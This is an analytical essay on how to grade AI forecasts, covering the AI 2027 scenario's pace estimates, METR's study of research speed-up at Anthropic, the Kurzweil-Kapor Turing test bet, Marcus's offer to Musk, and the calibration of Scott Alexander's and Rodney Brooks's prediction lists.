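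The time horizon has two pace figures because the authors had shared a graph with a mistake in it. Progress was 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, and 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from their April 2025 model, chosen from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The right figure for judging the model is 1.04, but 0.66 is fairer for judging the forecast that the public saw. The authors add that using their newer model in April 2025 would have given a result between the two.

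### Why the total can be 65%, 75% or 84%

AI 2027 contains 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. To get an overall pace, its authors averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

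A rough reconstruction shows how the same grades can produce both results. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power averaged exactly 1. For all 15 to average 0.75, the other eight must have averaged

$$\frac{15\times 0.75-7}{8}\approx 0.53$$

Suppose also that those eight fell evenly into four categories. The average of the five categories is then

$$\frac{1+4\times 0.53}{5}\approx 0.62$$

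Computing power makes up 47% of the first average and only 20% of the second.

The authors prefer to average by category because they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have, and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. They can also measure abilities directly. This is a good reason, and they can hardly have chosen the method to flatter themselves, since it made the scenario look slower. But weighting the categories equally is also a judgement, and someone who cared mainly about revenue would weight them differently. Forecasters can avoid most of this argument by publishing the weights with their predictions.

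### From a pace to a date

In the story, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At a constant pace of 0.65, reality needs

$$\frac{21}{0.65}\approx 32\text{ months}$$

to get there, which leads to December 2027. The end of 2027 in the story, 33 months after publication, becomes June 2029. Other paces give other dates.

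| Pace | Origin of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | February 2026, lowest result by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | February 2026, authors' summary | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | February 2026, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | February 2026, median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the start of the takeoff by eleven months. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, and counting to that month instead of January also moves the 0.65 estimate from December 2027 to March 2028.

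The forecasters expect the pace to change. Companies have been increasing their computing power and research staff very quickly, and the forecasters think this growth will slow. When they included the slowdown in their model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress would speed up as AI does more of the research. Their model includes automated software research but leaves out automated hardware research, which would shorten the takeoff. A single multiplier from the first nine months can't capture either change, because companies were still expanding fast then and AI was doing little of the research.

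Research speed-up, which drives the takeoff, is hard to measure even for the period so far. After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The scenario's authors then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the story. By the end of 2025, they thought the speed-up was about what they had originally assumed for the start.

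The measured pace of progress can depend on which starting figure is used, as an invented example shows. A forecaster assumes that AI currently makes research 1.1 times as fast and predicts that this will rise to 1.3 within a year. She later learns that the true starting figure was 1.0, and after a year she measures 1.1. Compared with her assumed starting figure, there has been no progress. Compared with the true one, research speed has risen by 0.1, which is half the rise of 0.2 she predicted, so the pace is 0.5.

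### Authors as their own graders

In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the authors said this grade was arguably too harsh, since AI had become clearly more useful to researchers during 2025. One critic had argued that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, because the authors estimated the speed-up at only 17% of what they had predicted. This objection has some merit, because a company could double its data centres without getting any closer to automated research.

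Readers also questioned the grades for claims without numbers, most of which the AI 2027 team judged to be on pace. One reader pointed out that the team's April 2025 graph gives OpenBrain's model Agent-1 an 80% time horizon between a week and a month of work. No known AI was close to that in early 2026, so the reader asked how the claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. This is the strongest objection. The team had graded a description of Agent-1, "great at helping with AI research", which a much weaker AI can also fit.

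Another reader objected to the grade for the bioweapons prediction. The authors had called it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. But Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher level, which is weaker evidence than a finding that its AI could help terrorists build a weapon.

A third disagreement was over the word "frequently". In the story, companies frequently update their models with new training. The reader took this to mean daily or weekly and proposed a grade of B or B minus. One author replied that continual learning of that kind doesn't begin until early 2027 in the story, so they had not predicted it for 2025.

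The authors recorded some of their own failures. They had imagined the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals but estimated the real lead at 0 to 2 months. They also admitted that one successful prediction, that the model would have written rules for its behaviour, was already true when they published.

Outsiders have reached different verdicts from similar facts. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong user concluded at the end of September 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario and that events had "substantially vindicated" its predictions for mid-2025. A reader replied that the scenario had come out only about four months before August. Four months' progress in five months is a pace of 0.8, and the benchmark scores were still a few points short. At that pace the takeoff would begin in June 2027. The reader also thought that predicting mid-2025 in April 2025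 deserved little praise. The reader was right about that, but such a short interval is also a reason not to read too much into the early misses.

### Later estimates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of its pace. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the team counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the very slow result on SWE-bench no longer lowered the average. It also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, but that probably lowered the average. The biggest error was in the prediction of how much the public cares about AI, because the survey the team had chosen showed no increase. The team suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

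Of the claims without numbers, the authors thought those in their chapter on coding automation in early 2026 were very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power for them, and the authors thought they would have heard if that had happened. Their forecast that Chinese models would lag by about six months was roughly right, since one analysis put the gap at seven.

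Kokotajlo used 75% as his estimate of the pace, which puts an "automated coder" in mid-2027. The team defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He compared the result with an estimate based on how much AI speeds up programmers. He thought the speed-up was 2 times, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

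$$\log_2 19\approx 4.2\text{ doublings}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60% would give early 2028, and was encouraged that his methods roughly agreed. But 60% is below the range in the same post, and at 75% the two dates are nine months apart. He gave the pace method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

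The research speed-up looked very different three months later, when METR published the findings of an 11-week study of Anthropic's research, conducted inside the company, on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

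*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. It used METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The update put this five months ahead of the scenario. November 2026 is 19 months after the scenario's publication, so if reality had reached the scenario's 24th month by then, the pace on this one measure would be 24/19, or about 1.26.

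A speed-up of 1.7 can be ahead of schedule even though the authors wrote in February that the scenario reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. The 1.9 is for software research alone, while the 1.7 is for AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. If software research normally supplied half of all progress, making it 1.9 times as fast would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.45.

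The change surprised the team. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Everyone on the team now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written the update quickly and that the modelling might contain errors.

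Outsiders can't fully check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. The estimate also covers only one company. It is better evidence than the company's own claims, but limited support for a revision of several years.

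The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

The technology writer Naam disagreed more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company and found that the length of task AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. He attributed the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks, which METR also acknowledges. This doesn't refute METR's estimate, since he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. Naam and METR could both be right if AI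 saves researchers a lot of time on small tasks but still can't carry out long projects alone. The scenario's forecast for 2027 requires AI that can do the long projects too.

That forecast will also be hard to settle. The authors assumed that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow AI development, but didn't say how much of a slowdown would void the forecast. The milestone also depends on whether a company would choose its AI or the best human researchers if it could have only one, and a company that has both never has to choose.

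## The Kurzweil and Kapor bet on the Turing test by 2029

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Unlike the *AI 2027* team, which chose its own milestones and later graded them, each man had to agree on the milestone with someone betting against him. They needed months to work out the rules.

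In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and with a machine. The machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell it from the people. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, hosts the wager as the first of its "Long Bets". Kapor and Kurzweil agreed that the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*).

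### Whether a machine could learn enough from books

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that most human knowledge about bodies, feelings and physical surroundings is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. He thought a machine that learned by scanning a library would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. He also recalled the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that were supposed to match human specialists. These programs attracted heavy investment but proved fragile and worked only in narrow fields.

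Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially while scientists worked out how the brain operates, partly by using scanners the size of blood cells. Engineers would then build a machine that used the brain's methods, and it would read all of human literature. He thought a machine without human-level intelligence could not pass a properly designed test by using tricks. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002), Kurzweil conceded that most experience is not book learning but expected machines to learn from dealing with people. He added that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it has to invent a life story and defend it, while the human contestants can describe their own.

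Neither man foresaw how machines would learn to converse. Developers trained today's chatbots mainly on enormous amounts of text. Kapor had expected a similar method to fail, and Kurzweil had imagined that developers would have to reverse-engineer the brain.

### The written rules

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose a third member whose position is between theirs. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. The committee then picks three judges and three human participants, called foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.

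Each of the three judges interviews the machine and the three foils by text for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session consists of at least three trials. The machine and the foils all try to seem as human as possible, and they may lie about their lives.

The machine has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

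Here is an invented set of rankings in which the machine narrowly meets the second condition.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The machine ties with foils B and C, and a tie is enough, even though one judge ranked it last.

Even a perfect imitation could fail this condition. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the machine would have only a 9 in 16 chance of meeting it, or about 56%. Without ties, it would have to finish first or second of four, a 50% chance, and ties add about six percentage points.

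The rules also leave a large gap here, because they require at least three trials but don't state how many the machine must pass. For a perfect imitation in three independent trials, the chance of meeting the ranking condition often enough would be:

| Trials the machine must pass | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

The first condition would lower these figures further. The committee would have to choose among these readings, and since the two bettors have opposite interests, the third member might decide the bet.

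In this bet, "by 2029" means before the end of that year. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes the test by then, and otherwise Kapor wins. Kurzweil can try more than once and needs only one success. The two men can change the general rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

### Goostman and GPT-4.5 against the rules

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. People congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he rejected the claim. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language wasn't English, which Kurzweil considered a restriction on the conversation. The interviews had reportedly lasted only five minutes, and he thought naive judges were easy to fool in that time. He then questioned the chatbot himself, asking how many marbles he would have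 if he added two to two, and it replied that it had forgotten the number.

In July 2014, *How hard should the Turing test be?* also pointed out that Goostman had passed a different test from the one in the bet. Kurzweil had objected to Goostman posing as a 13-year-old boy and to the short conversations. The first objection was weaker, because his own rules let every candidate invent a history. A machine could pose as a 13-year-old in the bet too, but it would have to keep this up for two hours with each judge.

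Turing himself mentioned a time of five minutes and a figure of 70% for how often interrogators would guess correctly. According to *Who are you?* (2026), this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his standard for passing, which was whether interrogators would be wrong about the machine as often as they were in a parlour game where a man impersonates a woman. *Who are you?* also describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players recognised the models only 60% of the time, so Turing's prediction seems to have come true about two decades late, at least for very short conversations.

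The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stronger test, which they reported in 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, knowing that one was a machine, and had to pick the human after five minutes. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them university students and others paid online participants. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives these results:

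| System | Chosen as the human, with a persona prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

A persona prompt is an instruction to play a particular kind of person with a particular writing style. When GPT-4.5 had one, interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. The models also passed in a replication with 15-minute conversations.

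Kapor expected feelings and social experience to give a machine away, but Jones and Bergen found that the successful models imitated human tone, humour and fallibility, which weakens his argument. However, the study didn't use the bet's procedure, and 15 minutes with two candidates is far less than the bet's two hours with one.

| Condition in the bet | Goostman, 2014 | GPT-4.5 with a persona |
|---|---|---|
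| Committee chosen under the bet's rules | Missed | Missed |
| Two hours per interview | Missed, reportedly five minutes | Missed, 5 or 15 minutes |
| Two of three judges call it human | No vote under these rules | No such panel, but 73% chose it over a person |
| Median rank at least equal to two of three foils | No ranking under these rules | No ranking, and only one person to compare it with |

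The 73% does allow a rough estimate for the first condition. If each judge independently has a chance *q* of calling the machine human, the chance that at least two of three do so is

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3$$

For *q* = 0.73 this gives 82%. At 0.36, the figure for GPT-4.5 without a persona, it gives 30%, and if long interviews by skilled judges brought *q* down to 0.2, it would give 10%. The calculation treats a forced choice between two candidates as if it were a separate verdict on each, so it shows only how sensitive the result is to the effect of longer interviews, which Jones and Bergen's study did not measure.

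*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later test in Finland, which addressed a different concern, that models might pass only in English. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, and the model met the preregistered standard for passing. With so few games, though, the results are also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time.

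### What the rules did not foresee

Kurzweil and Kapor's rules exclude judges and human foils who have brain implants or genetic engineering, or who have enhanced their intelligence with an external computer. Taken literally, the last rule would exclude anyone who works with a chatbot, so the committee would presumably apply it only during the interviews.

The bet's rules forbid judges from pasting the conversation into a classifier, and this ban would still help the machine. Antipov's Russian news report *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (2026) describes a large study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which fairly simple computer classifiers mostly spotted AI answers much better than people did. People who read finished conversations recognised only 47% of the AI's lines as coming from an AI. A judge who could use a classifier might do much better.

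Kapor thought judges would expose a machine through gaps in its knowledge. Judges can also spot a modern chatbot because it can do more than most people. If a judge asked for a summary of medieval tax law, a poem in Welsh and a computer program, an ordinary person would give up on at least one of them. Bergen said the models in his study won by making humanlike mistakes, and doubted that this was the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. So a machine has to appear less capable than it is to pass the test in Kurzweil's bet, although Kurzweil meant the test to measure human-level intelligence.

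Developers also train many chatbots to refuse certain requests. In a small live experiment that Antipov describes, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a mobile app, and they were right in all ten conversations. They asked about family, emotions and personal experience, and sometimes recognized the model by a typical refusal. Its typing speed and message length were also clues. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B without its safety restrictions, the judges no longer got every answer right. Removing the restrictions may have helped, but Llama 3 70B was also a newer model, so the experiment can't show how much refusals mattered. The bet's committee could remove the typing speed clue by delaying the messages, but whoever provides the machine would have to find one that will pretend to be human.

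A session also takes place only if Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation calls one, and the caller selects the machine. If Kurzweil or another committee member calls a session before the final one in 2029, they must also raise the money for it. The rules don't say who pays for the final session. Three trials take 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of foils' time, so wages are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Still, nobody seems to have held a session under these rules by late 2026. If nobody does, Kapor wins, even if any leading model could have passed.

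### Why two sites gave 85% and 60%

Barnett (2020) asked about this bet on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. At the end of October 2025, 525 forecasters on the site put the chance at 85%. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It resolves as Yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so no other Turing test counts.

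Suppose the whole gap came from the requirement for an announcement. Then

$$P(\text{announced}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{0.60}{0.85}\approx 71\%$$

That would leave a 29% chance of no announcement after a machine had passed. This is far too high if "passed" means success in an official session, because the foundation would have little reason to stay silent. It is more reasonable if the Metaculus forecasters were thinking about whether a machine could pass, since the 29% would then include the risk that nobody holds a proper session. The wording can therefore explain most of the gap only if many Metaculus forecasters ignored part of the question's title.

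Some of the gap probably has other causes. The two figures are three months apart and come from different crowds. Manifold's traders also have to tie up their play money for years to profit from a correct forecast.

A second Metaculus question suggests that the difficulty of the test matters at least as much as the announcement. In October 2025, the median forecast for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, which implies a chance of a little over 50% by the end of that year. That is about 30 points below the figure for the bet. The bet's interviews are also long, and Kapor's side would surely want informed and hostile judges. However, the rules don't require judges to have any expertise, so the committee could choose people who are much easier to fool.

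### Marcus's offer to Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters brought the pool to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks that Marcus compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. An AI would have to manage at least three of them to count as AGI. The terms include no formal test, so the verdicts below are rough judgements.

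| Task | How it looks in late 2026 | What a grader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch films and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Probably close, or done by a lenient standard | A set of films and a pass mark |
| Read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably done by a lenient standard | A meaning for "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not done | A number of kitchens and dishes |
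| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Disputed | A way to show that there are no bugs |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Partly done | A sample of proofs and a pass mark |

Musk could have won without the cooking task. In July 2025, Manifold's traders gave only a 39% chance that a robot would pass the easier "coffee test", which Marcus and Davis had in mind when they wrote the task, before 2029. With lenient grading, films, novels and proofs might already be enough for Musk to win. A strict grader could fail AI on all five tasks, because "bug-free" and "arbitrary proofs" allow no errors. By Anthropic's count, AI now writes most of the code the company merges, but programmers routinely merge code with bugs in it.

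Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk hadn't replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published their article. They argued that he should either accept or admit that his forecasts were "off-the-cuff hunches". His silence is weak evidence about what he believed, because they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, and he had little reason to answer if he would hardly notice winning it.

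If Musk had accepted, he would have had good reason to ask what "reliably" meant before the bet began. The main advantage of a bet over an essay or an interview is that a named opponent looks for loopholes and neither side can later change the claim alone. Kurzweil might have claimed Goostman as a victory in 2014 if he had not already agreed to two-hour interviews.

A bet doesn't normally state a probability. A person who risks an amount *a* to win *b* expects to gain only if

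$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

where *p* is the chance of winning. At equal stakes the threshold is 50%, so Kurzweil might have believed 55% or 95% when he agreed. If a machine passes in time, the first belief would earn a squared gap of 0.2025 and the second 0.0025, and nobody can tell which score he deserves. Unequal stakes would have revealed more. If Kurzweil had put up $15,000 against Kapor's $5,000, readers could infer that he thought his chance was above 75%, provided he cared about the money and not just the publicity. Even then, the number would describe his view in 2002, whereas forecasters on Metaculus can revise theirs every day.

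## Lists of dated predictions: Scott Alexander and Rodney Brooks

A long list of predictions can, at least in principle, show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, which a single bet like Kurzweil and Kapor's can't. In early 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each published such a list and promised to grade it. Alexander gave probabilities for what would be true in February 2023. Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, gave dates running to 2050.

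### What Alexander expected by 2023

Alexander fixed the grading date, 15 February 2023, at the top of his list, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) reproduces. His verdicts are in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023). These are the claims about AI:

| Claim for 2023 | Probability | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average person can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | True |
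| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | False |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | False |
| The average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | False |
| AI beats a top human player at the video game StarCraft | 70% | True |
| MIRI, an AI safety institute, still exists | 80% | True |
| AI risk feels more, equally or less accepted as a field | 50%, 40%, 10% | More |

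Alexander also made forecasts without numbers. He predicted that AI would achieve spectacular things and that people would deny these meant anything broader. If AI could produce images and stories on request, he wrote, everyone would agree that this was nothing like real art. He expected no obvious mass unemployment from automation. He later gave himself an A for these forecasts and wrote, "I think I nailed this."

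An outside grader might have been stricter, because Alexander had also written that nothing before 2023 would encourage anyone to change this dismissive way of thinking, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Still, it was impressive to mention AI producing images and stories on request in 2018, a year before GPT-2, even though he raised it only as a hypothetical.

His forecasts about society were more mixed. He was right that church attendance would fall (90%) and that the social justice movement would seem less powerful (60%). He was wrong that a US state would approve single-payer health care (70%). His worst forecast was the 1% chance he gave to the Supreme Court substantially overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which it did in 2022. He had thought this would take two new Republican justices and a startling break with precedent, and that it couldn't all happen within five years. Looking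 back, he thought he should have given it 5 to 10%.

The letter grades can be compared with Brier scores (lower is better), calculated here from his own verdicts on the yes-or-no claims.

| Subject | Claims | His grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | A | 0.06 |
| US culture | 6 | B+ | 0.03 |
| Existential risks | 4 | B | 0.06 |
| World affairs | 7 | B | 0.18 |
| Economics | 8 | B− | 0.18 |
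| Science and technology | 19 | C− | 0.13 |
| US politics | 13 | F | 0.22 |

Without the claim about *Roe*, the score for US politics would be 0.16, better than for world affairs. The F is mainly for Alexander's prose predictions that Republicans would move on from Trump and Democrats would tear themselves apart. The C− for science seems harsh, because although he was disappointed that so few exciting things had happened, he had given most of them low probabilities.

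Alexander couldn't tell whether he was better at technical forecasts than at social ones. He suspected he might only have made the technical ones vaguer.

### Checking the calibration

The table groups Alexander's 63 yes-or-no claims with a verdict by probability, which he didn't do himself. The "expected" column adds up the stated probabilities. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how far luck alone would typically move the count if he were perfectly calibrated and the claims were independent.

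| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Expected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 16 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20–40% | 20 | 3 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 60–80% | 17 | 13 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| 90–95% | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| All | 63 | 23 | 25.2 | 3.2 |

Every count is within about 1.3 standard deviations of the expected count. The overall Brier score is 0.141, slightly better than the 0.159 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with these probabilities would expect. Someone who knew in advance that 37% of the claims would come true, and assigned each a 37% probability, would have scored 0.232.

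The results look odder at individual probability levels, but one unlikely result among twelve levels is no surprise. All eight of the 30% claims failed, which had a chance of 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

One of those eight verdicts also seems to be a mistake. Alexander marked as false his prediction that NASA's SLS rocket would send an Orion capsule around the Moon, but the Artemis I mission did that in November 2022, without a crew. He may have meant a crewed flight, though he didn't write that. Correcting the verdict would raise his Brier score to 0.148.

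Claims made at 50% can't show much about calibration, however many there are. One of Alexander's six claims at this level was that no far-right party would be in power in any of six European countries. He could have given 50% to the opposite claim, that one would be, and a failure would have counted as a success. Alexander acknowledged the problem in a later list, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) covers, but said he was truly undecided about some things. Forecasts at 50% still count in the Brier score.

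A list also needs many more claims at each level than Alexander's has. For *n* independent claims at probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of hits is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 claims at 80% should expect 16 to come true, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, and would get between 13 and 19 right about 96% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" claims come true only 65% of the time would also land in that range about 60% of the time. Alexander made six claims at 80%, and five came true. Someone whose claims each had only a 60% chance would do at least that well 23% of the time.

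### The claims for 2028

Alexander ended his 2023 review with a new list of predictions for 1 January 2028. This time he gave AI more space than everything else combined, and predicted that this emphasis would look prescient even if his explicit forecasts were wrong. He didn't expect a singularity before 2028. The verdicts below are rough judgements as of late 2026.

| Claim for 2028 | Probability | Late 2026 |
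|---|---|---|
| A product like "AI plus an internal scratchpad" is useful enough for release | 50% | True, since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 |
| AI makes a short cartoon clip that roughly matches a request | 40% | True |
| AI makes a film as good as big-budget ones on request | 2% | Not yet |
| 350,000 Americans talk weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion | 33% | Probably true, but hard to count |
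| 350,000 Americans talk monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach | 5% | Unclear, as general chatbots don't count |
| AI writes poetry that Alexander can't tell from his favourite poets' | 70% | Only he can settle it |
| Gary Marcus can still find three fairly normal situations where the best AIs usually make ridiculous errors | 30% | Open |
| AI visibly moves a big indicator such as GDP or unemployment | 15% | Open |
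| An artificial pandemic worse than Covid | 5% | Has not happened |

The claim about companions requires only about one American in a thousand to have such a relationship. Alexander will also count it as true if he hears about these relationships often enough to make the number plausible, which is a lenient test. To grade the GDP claim, someone has to decide whether spending on data centres is a "direct effect" of AI. Alexander gives a cease-fire in Ukraine an 80% chance but sets no minimum length, so a truce of a few days might count.

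Alexander also predicted how the leading big technology company would compare with the leading AI-only company. He gave a 25% chance that the big company would be clearly ahead, 50% that it would have roughly caught up, and 25% that it would be clearly behind. But he listed Google among the big companies and DeepMind, which Google owned, among the AI-only ones, so if Google's models are the best, they could count for either category.

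It is too early to score this list, since most of the failures will become certain only in 2028.

### Why thirty claims can count as three

Claim for claim, Alexander's second list will also be weaker evidence than his first, because claims about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If AI progresses faster than a forecaster expected, it will probably do better than she expected at films, philosophy papers and computer games alike. The first list had the same problem on a smaller scale, since the 2020 presidential election settled four of its claims: that the winner would be Trump (20%), the Republicans (40%), Bernie Sanders (10%) and the Democrats (60%).

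Suppose *n* claims all have the same probability *p*, and the correlation between the outcomes of two claims is *ρ* on average. The correlation is 0 if knowing one outcome is no help in guessing the other, and 1 if the outcomes always match. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the share that comes true is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For *m* independent claims, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent claims the list is worth:

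$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 claims and an average correlation of 0.3, *m* is 30/9.7, or about 3. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 8. Adding claims hardly raises *m*, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.3, even 300 claims give an *m* of only 3.3.

If all 30 claims were given a probability of 80%, a calibrated forecaster would expect 24 hits. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is 2.2, so 17 hits would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If each pair of claims has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 6.8, and 17 hits could easily be bad luck.

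The formula assumes equal probabilities, which real lists don't have, and the 0.3 is an illustration because nobody has measured the correlation for claims like Alexander's. A forecaster can also lower the average correlation by including claims that fail when AI does well, such as the one about Marcus. The formula applies only to the overall hit rate, and thirty correlated claims can still be decent evidence of discrimination, because a surprise that raises the chances of all of them still leaves the likelier ones more likely than the rest.

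### Brooks's dates

Brooks wrote his list because he thought people underestimated how long it takes to get from a demonstration to wide use. The list covers self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review it every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He uses three kinds of date. "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means something will not happen before 2028. "BY 2031" means it will have happened by then. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

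Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score or check his calibration. A "no earlier than 2028" prediction is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so it is bold only if the date is late, whereas a "by" prediction is bold only if the date is early.

Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the list had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers had considered him a pessimist in 2018. In July 2026 he dropped the long tables and settled seven more predictions, some of them 18 months early (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

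| Prediction | Date | Brooks's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo served five in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 | Right |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Right |
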